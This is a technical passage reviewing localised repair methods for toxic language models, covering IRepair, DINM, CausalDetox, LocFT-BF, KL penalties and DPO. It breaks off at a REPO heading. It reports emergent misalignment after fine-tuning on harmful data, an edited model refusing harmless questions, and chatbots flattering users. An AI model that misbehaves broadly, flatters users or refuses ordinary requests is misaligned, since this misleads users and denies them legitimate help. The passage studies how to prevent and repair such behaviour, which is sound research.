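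This is useful, but it does not show that the block is responsible for the toxicity. Most words in a toxic continuation are ordinary, and the NLL counts them all. A block that handles grammar will strongly influence a toxic sentence because it strongly influences every sentence. One way to check would be to measure the norms on the matching non-toxic continuations too, and look for blocks where the toxic norm is unusually large by comparison. IRepair doesn't do this, although its training pairs would allow it.

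The gradient norm also depends on how a model's parameters are scaled. Each part of a GPT-2 block first normalises its input, then multiplies it by learned scaling factors and adds learned offsets. Doubling those factors and offsets while halving the weights of the matrices that come next would leave the model's output unchanged for every text, but it would double the gradient for those matrices. A block can therefore have a larger norm than its neighbour for reasons unrelated to toxicity or any other behaviour.

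A third difficulty is that the NLL's gradient is small for tokens the model already considers likely. A slur with a probability of 0.9 contributes a much weaker signal than one at 0.1, so the toxic words the model was most likely to write have the least influence on the choice of block.

Despite these problems, the norm does seem to carry relevant information, since IRepair removed far less toxicity when Imtiaz and colleagues made it update the least sensitive block instead. But the norm may only indicate which blocks are easy to influence, and updating those would also help a repair.

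### Evidence that the errors are concentrated

Imtiaz and colleagues averaged each block's sensitivity over 2,000 random toxic examples to see how toxicity is distributed. They defined the error density of a group of blocks as its average sensitivity per block, then compared the most sensitive fifth of the blocks with the rest.

| Model | Error density of the top 20% of blocks, compared with the rest | Top 20% of blocks' share of total sensitivity | Most sensitive block, compared with the second |
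|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 245.3% higher | about 46% | 28% higher |
| GPT-2 Large | 120.8% higher | about 36% | 8% higher |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1,137.7% higher | about 76% | 6.5% higher |

The shares in the third column can be calculated from the densities in the second. The abstract of the IRepair paper gives a single figure of 773 percent, but the mean across the three models is 501 percent. The source of the higher number is unclear.

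The three models differ a great deal in how concentrated the total is. It is strongly concentrated in GPT-Neo, where the top fifth of blocks accounts for about three quarters of it, while in GPT-2 Large the top fifth accounts for just over a third. Some excess in the top blocks is also inevitable, because ranking blocks by a measurement puts the highest values at the top.

GPT-Neo has the highest concentration of sensitivity in its top fifth of blocks but the smallest gap between its two most sensitive blocks, so a small group of blocks is highly sensitive and no single one stands out. Imtiaz and colleagues use the size of this gap to explain why a version of IRepair that always updated the same block generally did poorly. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where one block stands out most clearly. On that model, the fixed version worked about as well as the full method when both used a KL penalty.

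"Error density" is a somewhat misleading name, because it is the same gradient norm that IRepair uses to choose blocks, with all the same problems. Without the same measurement on non-toxic text, it's hard to know whether the top blocks in GPT-Neo are especially involved in toxicity or have large gradients on all text.

These figures are compatible with Yang, Sondej and colleagues' finding that DPO reduces toxicity through small changes in more than half of all feed-forward neurons. A fifth of GPT-2 Large is about seven blocks, which together have nearly 36,000 feed-forward neurons, so toxicity could be concentrated in those blocks and still involve tens of thousands of neurons. The figures also come from measuring where a small change would have the most effect, whereas Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured what changed during DPO.

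### Memory, computation and time

IRepair computes gradients for every block at each step to find the one to update, so changing fewer parameters does not necessarily reduce memory use or GPU time. The table shows peak memory and GPU time for a complete repair on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 12.9 GiB, 33 min | 27.0 GiB, 123 min | 22.3 GiB, 24 min |
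| DAPT + KL | 16.2 GiB, 24 min | 31.7 GiB, 57 min | 25.6 GiB, 12 min |
| DPO | 18.2 GiB, 12 min | 34.8 GiB, 22 min | 25.2 GiB, 17 min |
| IRepair | 13.7 GiB, 34 min | 24.5 GiB, 34 min | 19.9 GiB, 9 min |
| IRepair + KL | 16.7 GiB, 32 min | 28.6 GiB, 46 min | 22.6 GiB, 20 min |

Without a KL penalty, IRepair used about a tenth less memory than DAPT on the two larger models but 6 percent more on GPT-2 Large. It saves memory because it clears the gradients after the search and keeps new ones for only one block. DPO needed the most memory on both GPT-2 models, partly because it also runs a reference model.

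IRepair also needed more computation than DAPT, about 1.4 times as much per training token and between 1.1 and 3.7 times as much over a whole run. As printed, the figures in Imtiaz and colleagues' table imply that DAPT trained GPT-2 Large on about two and a half tokens. The units therefore appear to be wrong, and only the ratios are informative.

More computation did not always mean more time. On GPT-2 XL, IRepair took 0.43 seconds per iteration and DAPT took 0.63. Imtiaz and colleagues suggest that IRepair makes fuller use of the GPU. It may also be faster because the optimiser, which applies the updates, has to process only one block's parameters. The total times depend heavily on when training stopped, which ranged from 2,225 iterations for DPO on GPT-2 XL to 11,775 for DAPT, and each figure comes from a single run. The longest repair still finished in just over two hours, so for models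 of this size, training time seems a poor reason to choose one method over another.

The savings are larger if the developer chooses the layer before training. In *CogSteer*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained small add-on modules called adapters, either in every layer or in one layer from the middle third of the model. The single-layer version trained about 3 percent as many parameters and took 39 percent of the time on GPT-2 Large, 41 percent on Llama-2-7B and 69 percent on Mistral-7B. Testing candidate layers to find the best one takes extra time. The study is evidence about efficiency more than about repair, because its detoxification method works at run time.

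### DINM: one matrix in one layer

Before IRepair, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a much narrower repair in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. They worked on models that answer users' questions and wanted to stop attack prompts from eliciting harmful instructions. Their method, DINM, needs only one example, consisting of an attack prompt, an unsafe response and a safe one.

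DINM runs the model on both responses and compares the vectors after each layer (the same thing as a block here). It chooses the layer where the two differ most:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell} \left\lVert h_\ell^{\mathrm{safe}} - h_\ell^{\mathrm{unsafe}} \right\rVert_2$$

DINM then trains the second feed-forward matrix of that layer to make the safe response more likely, with a KL penalty to limit changes in the model's output on an ordinary question. In Llama-2-7B this matrix has about 45 million weights, or 0.7 percent of the model. DINM also adds an instruction to the end of every user's request to answer if the request is reasonable.

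The choice of layer has a similar weakness to the gradient norm. The vectors in a transformer tend to get longer as each layer adds to them, so the distance between two of them tends to grow too. The formula may therefore favour late layers whatever the responses are about.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of DINM to see what each part contributes, including one that edits a randomly chosen layer. The table gives the percentage of responses that their safety classifier judged safe, averaged over the original attack and four variations. The last row is the mean of the five scores they report for the unedited models.

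| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full DINM | 88.59 | 96.55 |
| Edit in a random layer | 80.26 | 67.88 |
| Edit without the added instruction | 81.74 | 80.33 |
| Added instruction without an edit | 64.75 | 71.64 |
| Unedited model | 43.70 | 46.10 |

The added instruction alone accounts for about half of the improvement. Editing the chosen layer rather than a random one also seems to help, by 8 points in Llama and 29 in Mistral. In Mistral, the instruction with a random-layer edit did slightly worse than the instruction alone. But in both models, editing the chosen layer also led to less fluent writing than editing a random one, so part of the difference could come from disturbing the model more, not from choosing a better location.

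An edit can improve a model's safety score by damaging its output. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied DINM to six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and counted repetitive output separately from unsafe output. With a strong edit, unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced little except repetition. One example reads "Car. Car. Car. Car", which a safety classifier counts as safe. Only Qwen2-7B became safer without noticeable repetition. In Mistral-7B, weaker edits caused less repetition but left many of the unsafe responses. With IRepair, an average toxicity score could also count repetition as safe, although IRepair's perplexity measurements should reveal such a severe breakdown.

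Wang, Zhang and colleagues had themselves reported repetitive text as a side effect. They also found that the edited Mistral sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city houses the International Criminal Court.

The explanation that Wang, Zhang and colleagues give for why DINM works also needs some caution, and they describe it as hypothetical. They argue that DPO steers activations around the toxic region, while DINM makes the region itself less toxic. As evidence, they report that DINM lowered a measure of the region's toxicity by 2.72 percent and did not shift the activations flowing into it. But those activations could not have shifted, because DINM edits only one matrix and leaves alone every part of the model that feeds into it. The 2.72 percent reduction also seems small beside the increase in safe responses from about 46 to 97 percent.

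### CausalDetox: choosing attention heads

A block is a fairly coarse target. In *CausalDetox* (April 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for smaller targets among the attention heads. They selected 18 or 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

Researchers often select heads by training a probe on each one and keeping those whose outputs best predict whether a text is toxic. A head can predict toxicity without causing it, however, for instance because it responds to the topic of a conversation. CausalDetox instead ranks heads by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a feature $Z$ that is present or absent, and with $Y = 1$ for toxic text, this is

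$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z{=}1) = 1 \ \text{and}\ Y(Z{=}0) = 0\big)$$

Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the probability that a text would be toxic with a feature and non-toxic without it. They estimate a bound because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text. Their linear model predicts toxicity from a head's output and 32 numbers meant to capture shared influences such as topic and style. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well those numbers capture these influences, and the researchers do not claim that it fully identifies causes.

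Two tests on Llama-3-8B checked the selection of heads. One steered the chosen heads away from toxicity at run time, and the other switched them off. The scores come from the Detoxify classifier and are scaled here to 0–100.

| Heads | Toxicity after steering 36 heads | Toxicity after switching off 36 heads |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Random | 24.5 | not tested |
| Best at predicting toxicity | 20.4 | 23.9 |
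| Highest PNS estimate | 17.3 | 20.9 |

Random heads made almost no difference to steering, so the choice of heads mattered there. Switching off the 12 heads that best predicted toxicity raised the toxicity score to 25.8, and switching off 36 of them more than doubled perplexity, from 13.0 to 30.5. Switching off the heads chosen by PNS raised perplexity only to 16.1. So a component that predicts toxicity can be a poor place to intervene. This is a further reason to test a measure such as IRepair's gradient norm by intervening on the parts it selects.

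Most of this evidence concerns run-time steering rather than repair. Wang, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the weights of the selected heads, which reduced toxicity from 25.0 to 22.0 with 18 heads and to 23.1 with 36. Both reductions are smaller than the difference of about 3.4 points between the unmodified model's scores on the two halves of the data. The training objective may be part of the reason. It rewards the selected heads for becoming better indicators of toxicity, with a KL penalty to preserve fluency, but doesn't directly reward the model for writing less toxic text. It makes more sense as preparation for steering, and steering the 36 fine-tuned heads reduced the score to 16.9.

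### LocFT-BF: choosing the place that does least damage

Developers could also restrict an update to one part of the model without believing that the fault is there. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from model editing, which aims to replace facts a model has learned. Researchers in that field had long treated ordinary fine-tuning as a weak method. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that it looked weak because earlier studies had implemented it badly.

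Those studies trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. Yang, Tang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Standard fine-tuning is breadth-first, which means it goes through the whole set of examples several times. When they trained a model depth-first on 1,000 facts divided into five groups, it ended up giving the right answer for 96 percent of the last group but only 51 percent of the first. With breadth-first training, every group reached at least 97 percent. Switching an existing method called FT-M from depth-first to breadth-first training raised its success rate on Mistral-7B from 41 to 100 percent.

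Yang, Tang and colleagues then looked for the best place to train by testing 160 locations in Llama-3-8B, five in each of its 32 layers: the whole layer, all of its attention part, all of its feed-forward part, or either of two feed-forward matrices. The model learned the new facts almost perfectly at nearly every location. The choice of location made much more difference to how well the model handled rephrased questions and how much of its general ability it kept. Training one feed-forward matrix in a later layer was usually a safe choice. They also tried updating several layers or the whole model, but dropped both because they performed poorly and damaged general abilities.

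The resulting method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training in larger batches with a location chosen in this way. It made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B with a success rate of 99.8 percent, and the model's average score on general tests fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. The model has 72 billion parameters, far more than any in the main toxicity comparisons.

The LocFT-BF results support localised training but not the software analogy. If nearly any layer can learn a correction, a developer doesn't have to find the layer where the wrong fact is stored, and may do better to choose one where changes have few side effects. The exact layer may not matter much. For the larger Qwen models, Yang, Tang and colleagues reused the best layer from the 7-billion-parameter version, matching it by number or by relative depth, and both choices had success rates above 98 percent. Toxicity may behave differently,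 since it is a tendency that shows up in many kinds of text rather than one answer to one question.

Their point about implementation may also apply to DINM. Dong and colleagues tried using DINM to correct ten unsafe behaviours in the same model, one after another. Failures fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. This is depth-first training, so later edits may have overwritten earlier ones. Training the same matrix on all ten together would show whether the problem comes from updating so small a part of the model or from the order of training.

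## The case for limiting how far outputs may move

LocFT-BF confines training to one place because changes there have few side effects. Developers can also limit side effects directly by letting any parameter change but using a KL penalty to keep the model's output on ordinary text close to what it was before. On this view, a change is harmful only if the model no longer predicts ordinary text as it used to, regardless of which parameters changed or by how much.

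Like full-parameter fine-tuning, this approach doesn't require anyone to find the fault. But the developer has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty and which text to apply it to, and a poor choice of either can leave the side effects in place or prevent the repair.

### How the penalty measures a change

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, for the same next tokens:

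$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines KL divergence as the expected log-ratio of two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, over tokens drawn from $P$. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes the result.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens and the third is an insult. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the repaired model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the repaired model first, the divergence is

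$$0.6 \ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.3 \ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.1094 + 0 - 0.0693 \approx 0.040$$

With the reference model first, it is

$$0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.3 \ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} = -0.0912 + 0 + 0.1386 \approx 0.047$$

The penalty for small changes is very small. If the repaired model had moved half as far, to 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15, the first figure would be 0.009 instead of 0.040.

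The order hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when a repair removes a token. If the insult's probability falls to zero and the other two tokens share its 0.2 in proportion to their own probabilities, the divergence with the repaired model first is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. With the reference model first, it is infinite. Imtiaz and colleagues put the repaired model first in IRepair + KL, which seems the better order for a repair because the penalty for eliminating an insult is then limited. This order heavily penalises the opposite change, where the repaired model starts to use tokens to which the reference model gave almost no probability.

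### The weight on each term

The combined loss in IRepair + KL is

$$L = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{NLL}(\text{desirable text}) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \parallel p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)_{\text{ordinary text}}$$

Imtiaz and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and chose 0.5, both here and in DAPT + KL. A change that lowers the NLL of the desirable text by 0.1 therefore lowers the total loss only if it adds less than 0.05 to the average divergence on ordinary text. The shift in the example above, repeated at every position, would add most of that 0.05.

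Other studies weight the penalty instead, using the loss $\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$. Apart from an overall factor, $\alpha = 0.5$ is the same as $\lambda = 2$, which is large by the standards of this literature. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares weights of 0.01 and 0.001 on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With 0.01, the models forgot almost nothing but learned the new task somewhat less well than under ordinary fine-tuning. With 0.001, they learned it slightly better but forgot a good deal more. The best results came from combining the penalty with replay, which mixes text like the model's earlier training data into the new training. At a weight of 0.001, this combination reduced forgetting more than sevenfold with no loss of learning. The effect of a given weight also depends heavily on the text to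 which the penalty is applied.

### The choice of reference text

Ideally the penalty would cover everything the model could read, but in practice it covers a sample. Imtiaz and colleagues had each model generate its own sample by giving it only the start-of-text marker and letting it continue, about 15,000 times with different random seeds. They then removed the texts that Perspective API scored above 0.5 for toxicity, about 1.2 percent. Text generated this way should resemble the model's training data, and the method works even when that data isn't available. The researchers did not try any other reference text.

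The penalty is an average over positions in this sample, so a context missing from the sample contributes nothing to the loss. A hypothetical model with two weights shows what can result. Its preference for a polite token over an insult is the sum of the weights active in the current context. Encyclopaedic text activates the first weight, dialogue activates the second, and the toxic prompts used in the repair activate both. The repair must raise the preference on toxic prompts by 2.

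| Training | Change in the two weights | Effect on toxic prompts | Effect on encyclopaedic text | Effect on dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy penalty on encyclopaedic text | 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The penalty protects encyclopaedic text completely but doubles the disturbance to dialogue, so the repair would look perfect if tested only on encyclopaedic text. A real model has far more weights, and training can often find a change that disturbs neither kind of text, but the loss does not favour that change.

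*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simple case, in which the model is a mixture of an old distribution and a new one. Both are already correct, and training adjusts only the share of each. If all the training data come from the new distribution, the loss is smallest when the old one's share is zero. The model loses the old skill unnecessarily, because no term in the loss refers to it. Language models are less vulnerable because they can respond to different prompts in different ways, so strengthening one skill need not weaken the other.

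Rare skills are the most at risk. A kind of text that makes up one in 100,000 of a model's outputs has about an 86 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 15,000. The sampling method made rare text even more likely to be missed, because at each step it drew only from the most likely tokens that together had 90 percent of the probability.

### The constraint inside DPO

DPO has no such sample of ordinary text, but it does have a KL constraint in its derivation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure it replaces, looks for a model $p$ that maximises

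$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \parallel p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. This problem has an exact solution, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also use:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the model:

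$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then assumed that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. Both responses have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving the quantity $z$ in DPO's loss. Replacing $p^*$ with the model being trained gives the loss.

Li and Wang's "no" for DPO is therefore true only in the sense that DPO has no explicit penalty. It does have a built-in constraint, whose strength is set by $\beta$, but at the usual values this constraint is fairly loose. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to 73 percent of people preferring the higher-reward response. If the reference model gives a polite token a probability of 0.20 and every other token has a reward lower by 1, the ideal model gives the polite token a probability of 0.9998 at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 0.40 at $\beta = 1$.

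Each pair in the toxicity data has only one preference label, so the loss keeps falling however large $z$ becomes. The learning rate and the choice of when to stop training probably do much to keep the model close to its reference. The constraint also applies only to the prompts in the pairs, whereas the penalty in DAPT + KL covers a separate sample of ordinary text.

### What a penalty prevented and what it cost

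The most detailed test of a penalty's drawbacks is only indirect evidence about repair, because it studied how to prevent misbehaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for ways to prevent emergent misalignment while customers fine-tune a company's model. Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. An ideal defence would stop the misbehaviour from spreading and still let the model learn the narrow task, even a harmful one.

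They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on four datasets, each with 6,000 subtly harmful answers: code with hidden security holes, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They held out a tenth of each. A second language model then judged the trained model's answers to 24 general questions and to 30 held-out questions from the training domain. They compared five kinds of defence:

- a KL penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$, applied to the training text itself
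- LDIFS, a penalty on the distance between the two models' internal vectors at every fifth layer
- a persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal vectors during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way
- an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that it is evil
- interleaving, which adds 5 percent of harmless examples, either random ones or ones that misaligned models find unusually hard to predict

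They also trained on three harmless tasks: OpSwap, question answering in Faroese, and school mathematics. OpSwap is algebra in which the operators change meaning, so "+" may stand for multiplication. A smaller model learned the school mathematics by reinforcement learning. The first two columns below are averages over the four harmful datasets, and the OpSwap column is averaged over the three levels with altered operators. All figures are percentages.

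| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain | OpSwap | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 | not tested |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
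| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 | not tested |

The KL penalty prevented 92 percent of the broad misalignment, but the model learned about half as much of the narrow behaviour. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty prevented 91 percent of the broad misalignment and reduced narrow learning by 58 percent. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it also reduced the share of general answers that were incoherent from 18 percent without a defence to 1.3 percent.

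OpSwap was the worst case, because the model learned nothing about the altered operators. Faroese was just as new to the model, which scored zero before training, but the penalty did no harm there. The 3-point gain comes from a single run, as do most figures in the table. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often real tasks would behave like OpSwap.

Changing the weight mostly trades one result for the other:

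| Weight $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

These averages include one success, on the code dataset, where a penalty weight of 0.03 reduced broad misalignment from 4.0 to 0.5 percent and kept nearly all of the narrow behaviour. No weight achieved both for the three advice datasets. Selected interleaving, which trains on other text instead of penalising changes in output, achieved both for all four datasets. It requires some already misaligned models to select the examples, but this step is needed only once.

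### Whether a shift in output predicts forgetting

If side effects depend on how far a model's outputs move, measuring that movement should predict them better than measuring how far the weights move. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* and found strong support. They were trying to explain why models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers the model didn't generate.

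The main experiment took a small image network that could recognise digits and clothing, trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL(original ‖ retrained), measured on the digit task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 percent, and measures of change in internal activations explained 52 to 55 percent. In language models with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, the KL divergence explained 71 percent.

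*RL's Razor* tested whether divergence causes forgetting in the image network by calculating which correct labels would require the smallest divergence from the original model. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The paper also examined an earlier report that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the weights, and traced this to rounding in a low-precision number format. At higher precision, training changed weights throughout the network and performance was just as good.

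This is the best evidence for constraining outputs whichever parameters change. It doesn't show that location is irrelevant, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the size of the weight changes and never restricted training to one part of a model. It is also hard to apply to repair, where the "new task" is responding to toxic prompts and the output has to change. If the reference model comes first in the divergence, a repair that nearly eliminates a likely insult has a very large divergence even if it changes nothing else. The finding is more useful for choosing between repairs that work equally well. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) states it only for models with equal success on the new task, and treats it as an assumption.

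Chen and colleagues, working at the same time with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, also found that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting, but they report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning also made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They attribute the low forgetting to training on the model's own current output. Training on answers that the original model had written beforehand was not enough, but having the model write new ones at the start of each pass through the data helped a great deal. The repair methods that Imtiaz and colleagues compared all use a fixed set of continuations, so they do not get this benefit.

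*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the prediction in two larger models that learned from new documents. The correlation between divergence and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, but each figure rests on only six models. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 also gave uneven results. Learning from invented news stories lowered Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics score from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty and to 36.2 with it, though the model learned less of the news with the penalty. In Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction-following score fell from 85.3 to 68.1 without the penalty and to 64.9 with it. LoRA kept the score at 80.8, but the model learned somewhat less. All these methods used the same learning rate, so better tuning might have helped the penalty.

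*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) also suggests that limits on the weights can matter. It reports that large robot-control models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning with LoRA, and that forgetting returned when the researchers removed either reinforcement learning or LoRA.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on output divergence as a complete account of forgetting, though its evidence comes from one model. In Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning preserved more earlier skill than supervised fine-tuning, even though its outputs ended up further from the original model's. It also preserved 68 percent of the attention heads that the original model relied on, against 52 percent for supervised fine-tuning. The comparison with Shenfeld and colleagues is indirect, because they measured divergence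 on the new task and this paper measured it on the old ones. The reinforcement learning also started from the model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, so the two methods had different starting points.

### When the penalty blocks the repair

A penalty for changing the output can oppose the very change that the developer wants. The conflict is most direct when the penalty and the training loss apply to the same text. With the reference model first, the loss $\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$ is then smallest at a weighted average:

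$$p = \frac{p_{\mathrm{train}} + \lambda\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{train}}$ is how often each token follows in the training text. At $\lambda = 2$, the weight equivalent to IRepair's, an insult that never appears in the training text would keep two thirds of its old probability. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it would keep only 9 percent. By this formula, the model in the OpSwap test should have learned most of the new algebra, so the weight alone doesn't explain its complete failure. Perhaps the penalty had the other order, which is harsher on answers that the original model found nearly impossible, or perhaps training ended too soon.

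Imtiaz and colleagues avoid most of this conflict by applying the penalty to separate text. In their experiments, the penalty seems to have helped the repair by allowing larger steps. With the penalty, the best learning rate was five times as high for DAPT and two and a half times as high for IRepair, and average toxicity was lower for both methods.

Limiting how far outputs may move still conflicts slightly with the repair, even when the movement is measured on separate text. The toxicity filter removes texts in which the model generated an insult, but keeps those in which an insult was likely and the model generated something else. For example, a harmless sentence containing "she's full of it" would pass, although GPT-2 medium assigns the highest probability after "of" to a swear word. If that probability were 0.3, removing the word would add 0.36 nats to the KL divergence at that position,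 with the repaired model as the first argument. This is negligible when averaged over thousands of other positions.

A penalty for moving outputs away from a reference set would noticeably interfere with repairing a fault that runs through ordinary text. A developer who wanted to stop a chatbot from flattering its users could not easily build the reference set from the chatbot's own conversations, because most of them might contain some flattery. If they did, the penalty would preserve the flattery along with everything else.

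## The case for narrowing the training objective

A developer who wanted to stop a chatbot from flattering its users might do better with a loss that acts only on the flattering sentences and leaves the rest of each conversation alone. Researchers call this kind of training "localised" too, but it differs from what IRepair does. IRepair restricts which parameters may change at each step, while its loss covers every token of the desirable text. A localised objective restricts what the loss acts on (chosen tokens, contexts or internal representations), and every parameter may still change. A method can make either choice without the other:

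| Parameters that may change | Loss covers whole responses | Loss aims at chosen tokens or representations |
|---|---|---|
| All | DAPT, DPO | REPO, described below |
| A selected part | IRepair, DINM | CausalDetox's fine-tuning of selected heads |

The main argument for a localised objective is that developers usually know more about which output is wrong than about which weights produced it. For example, it is easy to identify the insult in a toxic sentence, but finding the block of the model responsible for it is a research problem.

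### How two losses assign blame within a sentence

Suppose a training pair has the prompt "The new manager", the polite continuation "is a realist about deadlines" and the toxic continuation "is a moron about deadlines". DPO's loss uses only the total log-probability of each continuation, so its gradient pushes down every token of the toxic one with the same weight. The push on a token's own score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A loss restricted to the insult pushes down only that token. The probabilities below are invented.

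| Token in the toxic continuation | Probability | Downward push, whole-response loss | Downward push, token-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.40 | 0.60, cancelled | 0 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.70, cancelled | 0 |
| moron | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| about | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| deadlines | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |

The downward pushes on "is" and "a" cancel because the polite continuation has the same words in the same context and pushes them up equally. After the insult, the contexts differ, and nearly two thirds of the remaining downward push falls on "about" and "deadlines". The polite continuation pushes these words up after "realist", which should offset part of the damage because the same weights process both continuations.

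To reduce this misplaced blame, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give each token of the rejected response a weight $w_t$ in DPO's loss:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_t w_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})}$$

The method compares each rejected token's gradient with the gradients of preferred responses. If the two point the same way, penalising the token would also weaken behaviour that the developer wants, so the token gets a low weight. The formula is $w_t = \sigma(-s_t / \max|s|)$, where $s_t$ measures how closely the gradients align. Because the fraction lies between −1 and 1, the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and every harmless token keeps at least 37 percent of the weight of the most harmful one. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method beat DPO by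 an average of 0.97 points over 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, none of which measures toxicity.

DPO may not need much help identifying which tokens make a response bad. Across thousands of pairs, words like "about" appear in both polite and toxic continuations, so the updates to their probabilities should largely cancel, while insults appear almost only in the toxic ones. *From r to Q* (2024) plotted how far DPO had shifted the probability of each token in an answer with planted errors, and found that the shifts singled out the wrong statements. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) made a similar plot and found nearly uniform shifts, although several wrong tokens had lower values. Both findings rest on individual examples.

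There is some direct evidence that identifying which parts of a response are toxic helps reduce toxicity. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained a model by reinforcement learning on RealToxicityPrompts and scored its output after every sentence instead of once per response. Compared with scoring once per response, this reduced toxicity further in fewer training steps and produced more fluent text.

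### REPO: making toxic and polite text look alike inside the model

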